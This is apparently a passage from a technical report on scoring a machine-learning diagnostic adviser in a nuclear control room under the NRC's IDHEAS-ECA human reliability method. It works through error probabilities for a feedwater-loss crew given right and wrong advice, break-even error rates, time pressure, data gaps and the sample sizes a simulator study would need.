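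That figure gives q. The crew's response to a wrong or missing output is a separate quantity, which only experiments with people can measure. Skitka's students provide a first example of a weight for silence. Those whose aid gave no prompt missed more than 13 times as many events as those with no aid. This is close to TE7's weight of 14, but students using a joystick are a poor basis for a control room value. The information factor would also need a new column for detection.

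The score for confidence would depend on the gap between an adviser's stated confidence and its accuracy. If an adviser shows 92 percent confidence in its diagnoses of one type of accident and 60 percent of them are right, the gap is 32 points. Developers can calculate this from simulated runs, and they should do so separately for each type of accident, because a confidence figure can be accurate for routine trips and badly wrong for rare events. Turning the gap into a scale requires showing crews the same wrong diagnosis with different confidence figures and counting how many accept it.

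The scale would have to cover both overstated and understated accuracy, since an adviser that understates its accuracy encourages people to reject correct advice. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that poorly designed output led to either too much trust or too much caution. The displayed confidence would mostly affect whether people verify a diagnosis and whether they accept a recommended step. It should not be scored for detection, because reading the confidence figure correctly is not an error.

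**The crew's experience of errors.** Operators who have seen a hundred correct diagnoses in a row have less reason to check the next one. Those who have had a run of false alarms may ignore a correct warning. This affects all four functions, including execution, where operators stop comparing the list of steps with the plant. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that tested how far an aid's effects depend on the operator's experience with it, so the basic method exists. For a control room, researchers could give groups of crews different histories with the adviser, then show them all the same wrong diagnosis.

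The NRC's attribute for training frequency is a good model for the scale. Its weight on understanding is 1 for crews that train at least every six months, 1.2 for those that train every 6 to 12 months, and 10 after more than four years. A plant could record how long it has been since each crew last encountered an error by the adviser, in the plant or on the simulator. Planted errors in training would then lower the score. The training frequency attribute can be used as it is for skills that fade, provided that the analyst counts the time since the crew last practised without the adviser.

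The measurements for confidence and experience should produce starting probabilities instead of weights, because multiplying the 0.3 for misleading information by even a few weights takes it past 1. Several starting values would work better than that single one, such as one for crews that recently caught an error in the adviser's output and another for crews that never have. This would fit the existing software, which lets analysts choose a point between 1 and 10 on a graded attribute and interpolates between the known values.

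Licensed crews are scarce, which limits how fine the scale could be. At 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, the usual standards for experiments, detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.3 to 0.6 takes about 40 crews in each group, and detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about 200. A single plant could not supply either number of crews, and a crew that has been fooled once cannot be tested fairly again. Several plants with the same adviser would have to pool their simulator results, and even then they would probably learn only whether the largest effects are real.

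## The case worked through in numbers

The attributes and weights matter only for the total they produce. This section calculates totals for the feedwater crew because the NRC has published its full calculation for feed and bleed cooling without an adviser. The adviser and its errors are hypothetical additions, so the results illustrate how advice affects the method's totals and do not estimate the risk at any real plant. All totals come from unrounded values.

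### The crew without an adviser

The NRC scores four failure modes. Detection gets 0.003 because the crew tracks several competing signals, though fewer than seven. Understanding gets the minimum of 0.001 because no attribute applies. Decisionmaking starts at the same minimum and rises to 0.0012 with a weight of 1.2 for emotional stress. Execution starts at 0.001 for a straightforward procedure with many steps and rises to 0.003 with a weight of 3 for time pressure. The time pressure comes from a note in FR-H.1 to carry out the steps quickly.

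P_c = 1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997) = 0.0082

The NRC points out that an analyst could also say the procedure has only "a few" steps. The error probability for execution would then start at its minimum of 0.0001 and end at 0.0003, and the total would fall to 0.0055.

Other NRC staff reached different figures for the same action. Hunter, Pan and colleagues, in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, analysed it after a loss of offsite power. They left out decisionmaking, reasoning that a crew that understands the situation only has to follow the procedure, and arrived at about 0.004. In a harder variant, the condensate pumps might still supply the steam generators, and a crew could delay feed and bleed hoping this would work. For that variant they included decisionmaking, with attributes for stress and for goals that are difficult to prioritize,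 and the total rose to about 0.04. The NRC's standard plant models use 0.02 for this event at every pressurized water reactor.

These figures differ tenfold before anyone installs an adviser, partly because the scenarios differ and partly because the analysts made different judgments.

### The crew with right advice

Suppose the panel correctly shows a loss of heat removal, so the crew no longer has to track five signals at once. The probability of a detection failure then falls to its minimum of 0.0001. The probability for understanding is already at its minimum. The probabilities for the other two modes do not change, because the crew is still reluctant to release coolant and still operates every control.

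P_right = 1 − (0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997) = 0.0053

The adviser lowers the total by 0.0029, about a third. Most of the remainder comes from execution, which the adviser cannot perform. The reduction is also barely larger than the 0.0027 difference between "many steps" and "a few steps" in the tables, so a disagreement over which of the two applies can hide nearly all the benefit of a good adviser.

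Even this gain is a generous estimate, because FR-H.1 still requires the crew to check its gauges. An analyst could reasonably leave the probability of detection failure at 0.003, and correct advice would then leave the total unchanged. If the panel instead adds signals to track and the probability of detection failure rises to 0.01, the total becomes 0.015, nearly double the estimate without the adviser, even if the advice is always right.

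Another problem with the credit for detection is that a crew earns it by letting the panel do some of the monitoring, so the crew will be watching the gauges less closely when the panel is wrong.

### The same wrong advice scored five ways

Now suppose the panel shows an ordinary trip with auxiliary feedwater running. Detection stays at 0.003 and execution at 0.003, and the analyst changes only the functions that the chosen attribute affects. Five attributes are defensible, and each one describes something true about the situation:

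- SIC4: the crew cannot see how the software fails.
- SF4: the crew is biased towards the wrong strategy.
- PG7: no guidance tells the crew to seek confirming data.
- C16: the display and the steam generator levels conflict.
- Inf2: key information is misleading.

The stress weight of 1.2 still applies to decisionmaking. It multiplies the new starting probability for SF4 and Inf2. For PG7, the method's addition rule combines the stress weight with PG7's own weight of 30.

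| Attribute | Understanding | Decisionmaking | Total with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC4 | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 | 0.0012 | 0.0092 |
| SF4 | 0.026 | 0.026 × 1.2 = 0.0312 | 0.062 |
| PG7 | 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 | 0.001 × (1 + 29 + 0.2) = 0.0302 | 0.065 |
| C16 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.11 |
| Inf2 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 | 0.55 |

For Inf2, the full calculation is:

P_wrong = 1 − (0.997 × 0.7 × 0.64 × 0.997) = 0.55

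The highest total is 60 times the lowest for the same crew, panel and false message. Chang reports that NRC analysts using the method could not always tell whether an attribute applied to a situation, and that the agency is writing a desktop guide to make their choices more consistent.

### Whether Inf2 counts one message twice

The 0.55 depends on entering Inf2 under both understanding and decisionmaking. An analyst has reason to do so, because the table lists 0.3 in both columns and the worksheet covers each function separately. The same false message could also do harm at both stages, first by suggesting that the plant is healthy and then by making feed and bleed look like a needless risk.

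The rule about earlier functions counts against this, because the decisionmaking figure is supposed to describe only crews that have understood the situation correctly. Those crews have already rejected the "ordinary trip" message and know that the steam generators are drying out. The figure of 0.36 would mean that more than a third of them then fail to act because of that message. They might hesitate for other reasons, but the attributes for stress and conflicting goals cover those.

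With Inf2 under understanding alone, the total is:

1 − (0.997 × 0.7 × 0.9988 × 0.997) = 0.305

This figure is better for a display that gives only a diagnosis. A second entry would require another piece of false information that matters even to a crew with the right diagnosis, such as an overestimate of the time left before the feed and bleed limit.

SF4 and PG7 also appear under both functions, so the same reasoning applies to them. Counted under understanding alone, SF4 gives 0.033 and PG7 gives 0.037, about half their earlier values. Correcting the double count narrows the range from 60-fold to about 33-fold. The choice of attribute matters much more than the number of functions it appears under.

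### Mixing right and wrong advice

Nobody knows beforehand whether the advice will be right, so the analyst has to combine the two cases. The NRC allows analysts to model one human failure event as two or more events, one for each representative situation, and gives the example of a more experienced and a less experienced crew. Right and wrong advice can be separate situations in the same way, so the mixture used earlier for understanding extends to the whole action, with q again the chance that the advice is wrong:

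P_total = (1 − q) × P_right + q × P_wrong

The adviser stops helping when this equals P_none, the 0.0082 for the crew without one. Solving for q gives the break-even rate:

q* = (P_none − P_right) ÷ (P_wrong − P_right)

The numerator is always 0.0029. For Inf2 under both functions, the denominator is 0.5547 − 0.0053, or 0.5494, so q* is 0.0053. The adviser could be wrong in at most about one in 190 losses of feedwater without doing harm.

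| Scoring of wrong advice | Total if q is 1% | Total if q is 5% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC4 | 0.0053 | 0.0055 | 74% |
| SF4, both functions | 0.0059 | 0.0081 | 5.1% |
| PG7, both functions | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 4.8% |
| C16 | 0.0063 | 0.010 | 2.9% |
| Inf2, understanding only | 0.0083 | 0.020 | 1.0% |
| Inf2, both functions | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.5% |

By rule of thumb, n error-free test runs put the error rate below about 3 ÷ n. A developer would therefore need about 60 independent runs without an error to show that the adviser meets the 4.8 percent limit, and about 570 to show that it meets the 0.5 percent limit. The amount of testing the adviser needs depends on which attribute the analyst chooses.

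The 74 percent break-even rate is hard to believe, because it implies that software that misdiagnoses seven out of ten losses of feedwater would still make the plant safer. The figure is high because SIC4 only doubles a very small probability and the calculation assumes that the crew reads its gauges as carefully as before. If the analyst also marks TE7, poor training on the limits of information sources, the probability of a detection failure rises from 0.003 to 0.042. The total with wrong advice becomes 0.048 and the break-even rate falls to about 7 percent, so SIC4 alone is a poor way to score a crew that has come to depend on the panel.

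The break-even rates also need a correction when a stuck flow sensor causes the wrong advice. The 0.0082 applies to a crew whose gauges all work, but a stuck sensor would give a crew without an adviser the same false reading. Suppose the sensor sticks in 1 percent of these accidents. If the analyst scores misleading information at 0.3 for both crews, the total is 0.011 without the adviser and 0.0083 with it. The adviser then helps no matter how often the sensor sticks, because both crews get the same score for the false reading.

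That is too favorable to the adviser if its diagnosis makes the false reading more convincing. Without the panel, the crew might treat the disagreement between flow and levels as unresolved, which fits the 0.05 level of Inf2. The adviser would then raise the probability of misunderstanding from 0.05 to 0.3, and it would no longer help if the sensor stuck in more than 1.1 percent of accidents. The rates in the table still apply to mistakes the software makes when the gauges are sound.

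The break-even rate is higher in a harder variant of the accident, in which Hunter and colleagues expected crews to hold out for the condensate pumps. Their scores give a total of 0.044 before rounding and without the time term. Suppose a correct recommendation settles the conflict between goals and leaves only the stress, and the panel also removes the detection load. The total then falls to 0.0024. With Inf2 under understanding alone, wrong advice gives 0.33, and the break-even rate is about 13 percent instead of 1 percent. Nobody has measured whether a recommendation ends a crew's hesitation, so 13 percent is an upper figure for this variant. Even so, the comparison shows that an adviser would help a crew tempted to wait much more than a well-practised crew with a clear procedure, which has little to gain.

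### The time term

The totals so far leave out P_t, the probability that a crew acting correctly runs out of time. The NRC treats both the time required and the time available as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each time follows a normal distribution. It assumed that 80 percent of crews need between 8 and 11 minutes and that the time available has a 50 percent chance of falling between 18 and 22 minutes. These assumptions give medians of 9.4 minutes required and about 20 minutes available, with logarithmic standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.15.

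When both distributions are lognormal, P_t has a simple formula:

P_t = Φ[(ln 9.4 − ln 20) ÷ √(0.12² + 0.15²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With the unrounded medians, the expression in brackets is −3.90 and P_t is about 0.00005, which adds almost nothing to 0.0082. The NRC got the same result from a million simulated draws. With other shapes for the two distributions, it got P_t values from 0.00001 to 0.0035.

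An adviser lengthens the time required when the crew has to work out why the panel and the gauges disagree. Chang explains that IDHEAS defines the time required as the time a crew needs when it makes no cognitive errors. Under this definition, three minutes spent reaching the right conclusion count toward P_t. If the crew instead believes the panel for three minutes and then corrects itself, it has made an error, and the analyst should treat the correction as recovery.

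The table adds a delay to the median time required and keeps the spread fixed. The last column uses a spread of 0.28. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived this value from simulator data on control room actions, and the NRC offers it to analysts who have only a single estimate of the time.

| Extra minutes | P_t with a spread of 0.12 | P_t with a spread of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |
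| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.15 |

With the narrow spread, a three-minute delay makes the time term almost as large as the crew's whole cognitive error probability, and a five-minute delay makes it more than five times that probability. Even correct advice raises the total error probability if reconciling views takes too long. With a three-minute delay, the total is 1 − (0.9947 × 0.9931), or 0.012, compared with 0.0082 without the adviser. The benefit disappears at a delay of about 2.3 minutes.

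The spread in crew times matters as much as the delay. With a spread of 0.12, the slowest one in twenty crews takes at least 22 percent longer than the typical crew. With a spread of 0.28, it takes at least 58 percent longer, and the time term is larger than the cognitive term even with no delay. Chang reports simulator data for short actions in which the slowest one in twenty took up to six times the median. Entering that spread here would give a P_t of about 0.25, but it would be wrong to use it directly because the data include crews that made mistakes and recovered, whom the definition excludes. In their own analysis, Hunter and colleagues assumed a median of 5 minutes against a fixed limit of 20. They got a P_t of 0.02 if the slowest one in twenty took three times the median, and 0.0005 if they took twice the median.

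With a wide spread of 0.28, the delay that cancels the benefit of right advice shrinks from 2.3 minutes to about 20 seconds. But if right advice saves the crew a minute, P_t falls from 0.009 to 0.003, which is twice the gain from detection.

### What a check is worth

A check against the steam generator levels lowers the probability of believing wrong advice, but it takes time whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose a procedure step and regular practice lower Inf2 from 0.3 to 0.05, under understanding alone. The check takes one minute when the advice is right and three when it is wrong, because the crew then has a disagreement to resolve. With the narrow spread, the totals including time are:

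| | No check | Check against the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 0.0053 | 0.0057 |
| Wrong advice | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| Total if q is 1% | 0.0083 | 0.0062 |
| Total if q is 5% | 0.020 | 0.0085 |
| Break-even q | 1.0% | 4.5% |

The check raises the probability of failure by 0.0003 when the advice is right and lowers it by 0.24 when the advice is wrong, so it reduces the overall probability of failure if the adviser errs more than about once in 800 accidents. It also lets the plant tolerate an adviser that is wrong more than four times as often.

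With a spread of 0.28, the minute spent checking raises P_t much more. The crew that checks correct advice has a total of 0.026, worse than the 0.017 for a crew with no adviser. Whether the check is worthwhile then depends on when the crew does it. The clock for P_t starts at the cue, when the levels reach the feed and bleed limit, which the NRC puts 7 to 25 minutes after the loss of main feedwater. A crew that compares the diagnosis with the falling levels before the cue, while it is still trying to restore feedwater, uses none of the 20 minutes it will need later.

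## What the numbers rest on

The highest totals for the feedwater crew with wrong advice come from one entry, the 0.3 for misleading information. NRC staff produced that value and the rest of the IDHEAS-ECA tables from the human error data they had in July 2019, and used judgement where the data were lacking.

### From old studies to a table of probabilities

The NRC keeps its error data in IDHEAS-DATA, which its staff compiled through an extensive literature review and sorted by failure mode and attribute. According to Xiao and colleagues, the collection has 27 tables, and the first three hold data for the base factors. Other tables cover the remaining factors, how factors interact, and the lowest error rates that people achieve.

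Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, explain that analysts had made little use of existing data, partly because its formats did not match those of HRA methods. IDHEAS gives studies from different fields a common format. For each study, the staff identify which mental function failed and which attributes made the task harder, then enter the error rate under that function and those attributes. A study that records only that people misdiagnosed a fault can go under the general failure of understanding, while one that records which step went wrong can go under a more detailed mode.

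The events that students missed in Skitka's study belong under detection, but neither poor training on the aid's limits nor bias is a good match among the attributes.

The collection also has many gaps. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, counted 133 attributes, 28 kinds of mental step and 555 combinations of the two with an error probability. About 85 percent of the 3,724 possible combinations therefore had none, although many of those would make little sense. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, wrote that ideally the same people would repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and researchers would do this for every possible context.

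The NRC staff turned the collection into tables for IDHEAS-ECA. When they had several data points for one value, they anchored it on error data that nuclear plants had collected systematically. They considered laboratory experiments with students the least useful and used them only to adjust the uncertainty. When a few data points mixed several attributes or failure modes, they estimated a range and took the middle. They then compared the results with published rankings of which errors and factors matter most.

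Under the first rule, most of the existing evidence about advisers would carry little weight, because it comes from students and doctors. The tables also give single values without ranges, and the staff put the sources for each value in a separate document. An analyst who reads 0.3 therefore can't tell from the table whether many studies support it or only one.

### Whether any entry concerns people using learned software

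In describing how they built the tables, the staff do not mention people using machine-learning software. The nearest attributes, such as an opaque system or an unclear division of work between people and automation, apply to automation in general. The main experiments that gave wrong AI advice to radiologists, physicians and tutors all appeared after the July 2019 cut-off, so they could not have influenced the values.

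The published collection is newer than the tables. NRC staff released it in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* and added *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July. An analyst checking whether either includes a study of machine-learning software should start with the data on system transparency, training and misleading information. Such a study would not change an IDHEAS-ECA estimate until the NRC revises the tables.

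### How the NRC has tried out the method

In 2019, six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software to calculate error probabilities for strategies that use portable equipment in severe conditions. They started with the software, so they chose attributes and calculated results but did not analyse the scenario, define the failure event, choose the failure modes or examine the uncertainties. The NRC concluded that the exercise was "neither verification nor validation" and that it confirmed only that people could use the tables and software to get a number.

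The missing steps matter because, as the NRC acknowledges, earlier benchmark studies found that differences in this preparatory work are an important source of disagreement between analysts. For a control room with a machine-learning adviser, an analyst uses these steps to decide whether judging the advice is part of the task and whether the crew can still fail at understanding.

In 2021, an NRC work group developed the dependency guidance, and six analysts applied it and IDHEAS-ECA to six examples. The NRC's report on IDHEAS-ECA mentions this exercise only briefly and gives no results.

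The agency has also been re-evaluating failure events in its standard plant models. Hunter and colleagues began with feed and bleed, for which their estimate of 0.004 is a fifth of the models' 0.02. This comparison does not test the method, because the 0.02 is an industry average from reviews at Idaho National Laboratory, not an observed failure rate. The analysts also worked with the method's developers to apply it properly, so the exercise does not show how an outside analyst would do. Hunter and colleagues add that if analysts thought the crew might hesitate, the cognitive error probability could rise to 0.02, eliminating the difference from the plant models.

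The exercise exposed weak points in the inputs. Four plants estimated that their crews need 8, 7 to 8, 3 and 2 minutes for the action, although their procedures should be nearly identical. Hunter and colleagues also found that the NRC needs more specific guidance on how to count competing signals. They counted all alarms with the same underlying cause as one signal, which left the crew with at least two, whereas the NRC's example counted five parameters. Both counts fall in the same band, so the choice made no difference. The choice could matter with an adviser, because the diagnosis and the countdown raise the NRC's starting probability for detection only if they count as separate signals.

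The re-evaluations have continued. Smith's *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17* presents the staff's evaluations of several of the most risk-significant events. It was published in January 2025, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letters* page.

None of these accounts reports how closely independent analysts agreed after completing all eight steps, or compares the method's predictions with what crews did. Two benchmark studies, published in 2014 and 2016, made that kind of comparison for other HRA methods before IDHEAS-ECA existed. The NRC still listed testing and validation as future work in 2022. A useful first test for machine-learning advisers would be to give several analysts the same description of a crew whose panel shows a wrong diagnosis, since a single analyst can get totals that differ 60-fold by choosing different attributes.

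### One reviewer's objections

John Stetkar, a risk consultant, sent the NRC 98 pages of comments on the first version of the method. He asked for no formal reply, so the best evidence of how the staff responded is the text they published afterwards.

The 2022 report seems to accept one objection in full. Stetkar (2020), in *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, complained that the summary of the method left out the step for analysing uncertainty, and that the table of steps had blank entries for it. This made uncertainty look like an afterthought. The 2022 report includes the step in the summary and fills in the entries.

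The staff kept the five failure modes, which Stetkar called "a very significant simplification" of the set in IDHEAS-G. He doubted that analysts using so few modes would find the most important causes of a failure, and pointed out that dependency analysis also relies on those details. The NRC simplified the set because the full one takes a lot of time to use, and it wanted a method for exploring "what-if" questions quickly. An analyst can address both concerns by calculating with the five modes and recording the detailed ones beside the result, at least for errors that involve the adviser.

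Stetkar's objection about scenarios is the most relevant to advisers. He argued that the guidance treated the PRA as a fixed input and did not prompt analysts to look for variations that might affect people differently. A wrong diagnosis on the panel is one such variation. In the 2022 report's worksheet, the analyst still bases the account of events on the event tree that contains the action. If that tree has no branch for wrong advice, the worksheet's instruction would not lead the analyst to add one. Stetkar also wanted the account to include anything that might distract the crew, even if the PRA does not model it. That would include an adviser that raises false alarms about unimportant equipment.

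In *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, Stetkar (2020) noted that the staff had deleted a detailed decisionmaking mode, "Misinterpretation or misuse of selected information", from the latest draft of IDHEAS-G. He asked which of the remaining modes covered someone who gathers the right information and then uses it badly. A supervisor who treats several outputs from one stuck sensor as independent evidence makes this error.

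### Studies of digital control rooms

Four recent papers apply IDHEAS to digital or automated control. Only one of them measured how often people make errors, and it did not test a system that gives advice.

That paper is Xiao and colleagues' study of interfaces and procedures in Chinese plants. Six graduate students with training in plant operation looked up and verified values on a simulator, and made 22 errors in 518 checks, or 4.25 percent. Individual rates ran from 2.3 to 7.0 percent, a spread no larger than chance would produce. The researchers built traps into every scenario, such as nearly identical parameter codes. The experiment had no matching set of tasks without traps, so it can't supply a weight. The 22 errors include four cases of hesitation or giving up and four miscellaneous ones, so the rate of errors that an analyst could assign to a failure mode is closer to 2.7 percent.

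The paper's analysis of 59 event reports is weaker than its headline figures suggest. The 42.6 percent figure for interface deficiencies covers only the 47 less serious events. Across all 59, 22 events (37 percent) had such deficiencies. Procedural deviations occurred in 19 of those 22 events and in 27 of the other 37, which gives the odds ratio of 2.35. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 10.

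In the second paper, on NuHF-Claw, Xiao and colleagues use a language model to estimate the cognitive error probability from IDHEAS-ECA, and a computer model of human thinking to estimate how long the operator needs. The time estimate uses the NRC's spread of 0.28. The researchers recruited three graduate students for a reactor shutdown exercise, though they later refer to six participants. They found that the predicted times fitted the recorded cursor movements, but they did not report an error rate to compare with the predicted error probability. The participants marked each step on a verification card, which eliminated errors of omission during the baseline sessions.

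Wen's study of process safety also calculated human error, combining ranges from IDHEAS-DATA with equipment failure rates in a network of linked probabilities. For a vessel that separates gas from liquid, the network gave an accident probability between 0.0000076 and 0.00011. The "AI" in the study is an ordinary control system with alarms and automatic shutdown, and Wen states that machine-learning controllers were outside its scope. Wen took error probabilities for 15 factors directly from IDHEAS-DATA without following the full IDHEAS procedure, so the results are not strictly IDHEAS estimates.

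The fourth, *InSight-R* (2025), proposes linking measurements of an interface to the performance-influencing factors in IDHEAS-ECA, which mostly describes interfaces in words. This could help analysts agree on whether an attribute applies. For a machine-learning adviser, someone would still have to measure how often people err at each value of the interface measurements.

The calculated results cannot be evidence for the IDHEAS numbers, because those numbers were inputs to the calculations. If the 0.3 for misleading information is too high, a language model that takes that value from the table will repeat the error.

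### What a simulator study could show

A simulator study with an adviser could provide independent evidence, but only for some of the numbers. The usual formula for comparing two error probabilities, p₁ and p₂, at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of independent trials in each group. For 0.03 and 0.3, the formula gives n = 7.85 × 0.2391 ÷ 0.0729, or about 26. A correction for small samples raises this to about 33. The table applies the uncorrected formula to the feedwater crew's scores.

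| Question | Error probabilities | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does wrong advice make the crew fail more often than no adviser? | 0.0082 and 0.305 | 20 |
| Does one display mislead ten times as many crews as another? | 0.03 and 0.3 | 26 |
| Does practice in checking the levels work as well as the tables imply? | 0.05 and 0.3 | 33 |
| Does poor training on the adviser's limits make crews miss cues? | 0.003 and 0.042 | 220 |
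| Does right advice help a well-practised crew? | 0.0053 and 0.0082 | 12,600 |
| Does opaque software double the rate of misunderstanding? | 0.001 and 0.002 | 23,500 |
| Does a weight of 1.1 hold? | 0.001 and 0.0011 | 1.6 million |

Researchers could therefore measure the harm from wrong advice with a few dozen crews, but no simulator programme could show the benefit of right advice in an accident that crews already handle well. A plant owner who wants evidence of a benefit should test the adviser on unfamiliar accidents. Detecting a drop in the crew's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, for instance, takes about 96 trials per group.

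A single group of crews could also narrow the choice between attributes, which causes much of the spread in the totals. Suppose 26 crews face the same wrong diagnosis. If the true probability of a crew believing it is 0.03, close to the values from the attributes for bias and missing guidance, almost certainly no more than three crews will believe it. If the probability is 0.3, the expected number is about eight. Choosing the higher probability when four or more crews believe the diagnosis, and the lower one otherwise, would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time in either case.

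If none of n crews fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3 ÷ n, the same rule used for error-free software runs. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20) ÷ n when p is small, and ln(20) is close to 3. With 26 successful crews, the bound is about 0.11, which rules out 0.3 but not 0.1. Supporting the NRC's minimum of 0.001 for understanding would take about 3,000 crews without a failure, and supporting its minimum of 0.0001 for detection would take about 30,000.

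Testing each crew several times reduces the number of crews needed but increases the number of trials, because trials from the same crew are not independent. With m trials per crew and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each crew does four trials with a correlation of 0.3, the 26 trials become about 50, which takes 13 crews. Repeated testing works only while the crews don't know that the display has been wrong.

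Simplified simulators are another source of trials. *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis and Its Data Collection Framework* proposes a way to infer full-scope simulator results from simplified ones at reasonable cost. For a machine-learning adviser, such trials would be more convincing as evidence of the ratio of failure rates between two displays than of how often licensed crews fail.

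Routine training could add data from licensed crews. The NRC's SACADA programme collects performance ratings from simulator training and counts unsatisfactory ratings as errors. For sessions with an adviser, instructors would also have to record what the panel displayed and whether the crew compared it with the gauges.

The NRC wants to combine new data with existing estimates by Bayesian updating, in which each estimate starts with a weight and shifts as results come in. Suppose the staff gave the 0.3 the weight of 10 trials with 3 failures, and then 2 of 26 crews believed a wrong diagnosis. The new estimate would be (3 + 2) ÷ (10 + 26), or 0.14, so one modest study would roughly halve it. If the staff gave the 0.001 minimum the weight of 1,000 trials with 1 failure, 26 crews without a failure would lower it only to 0.00097.
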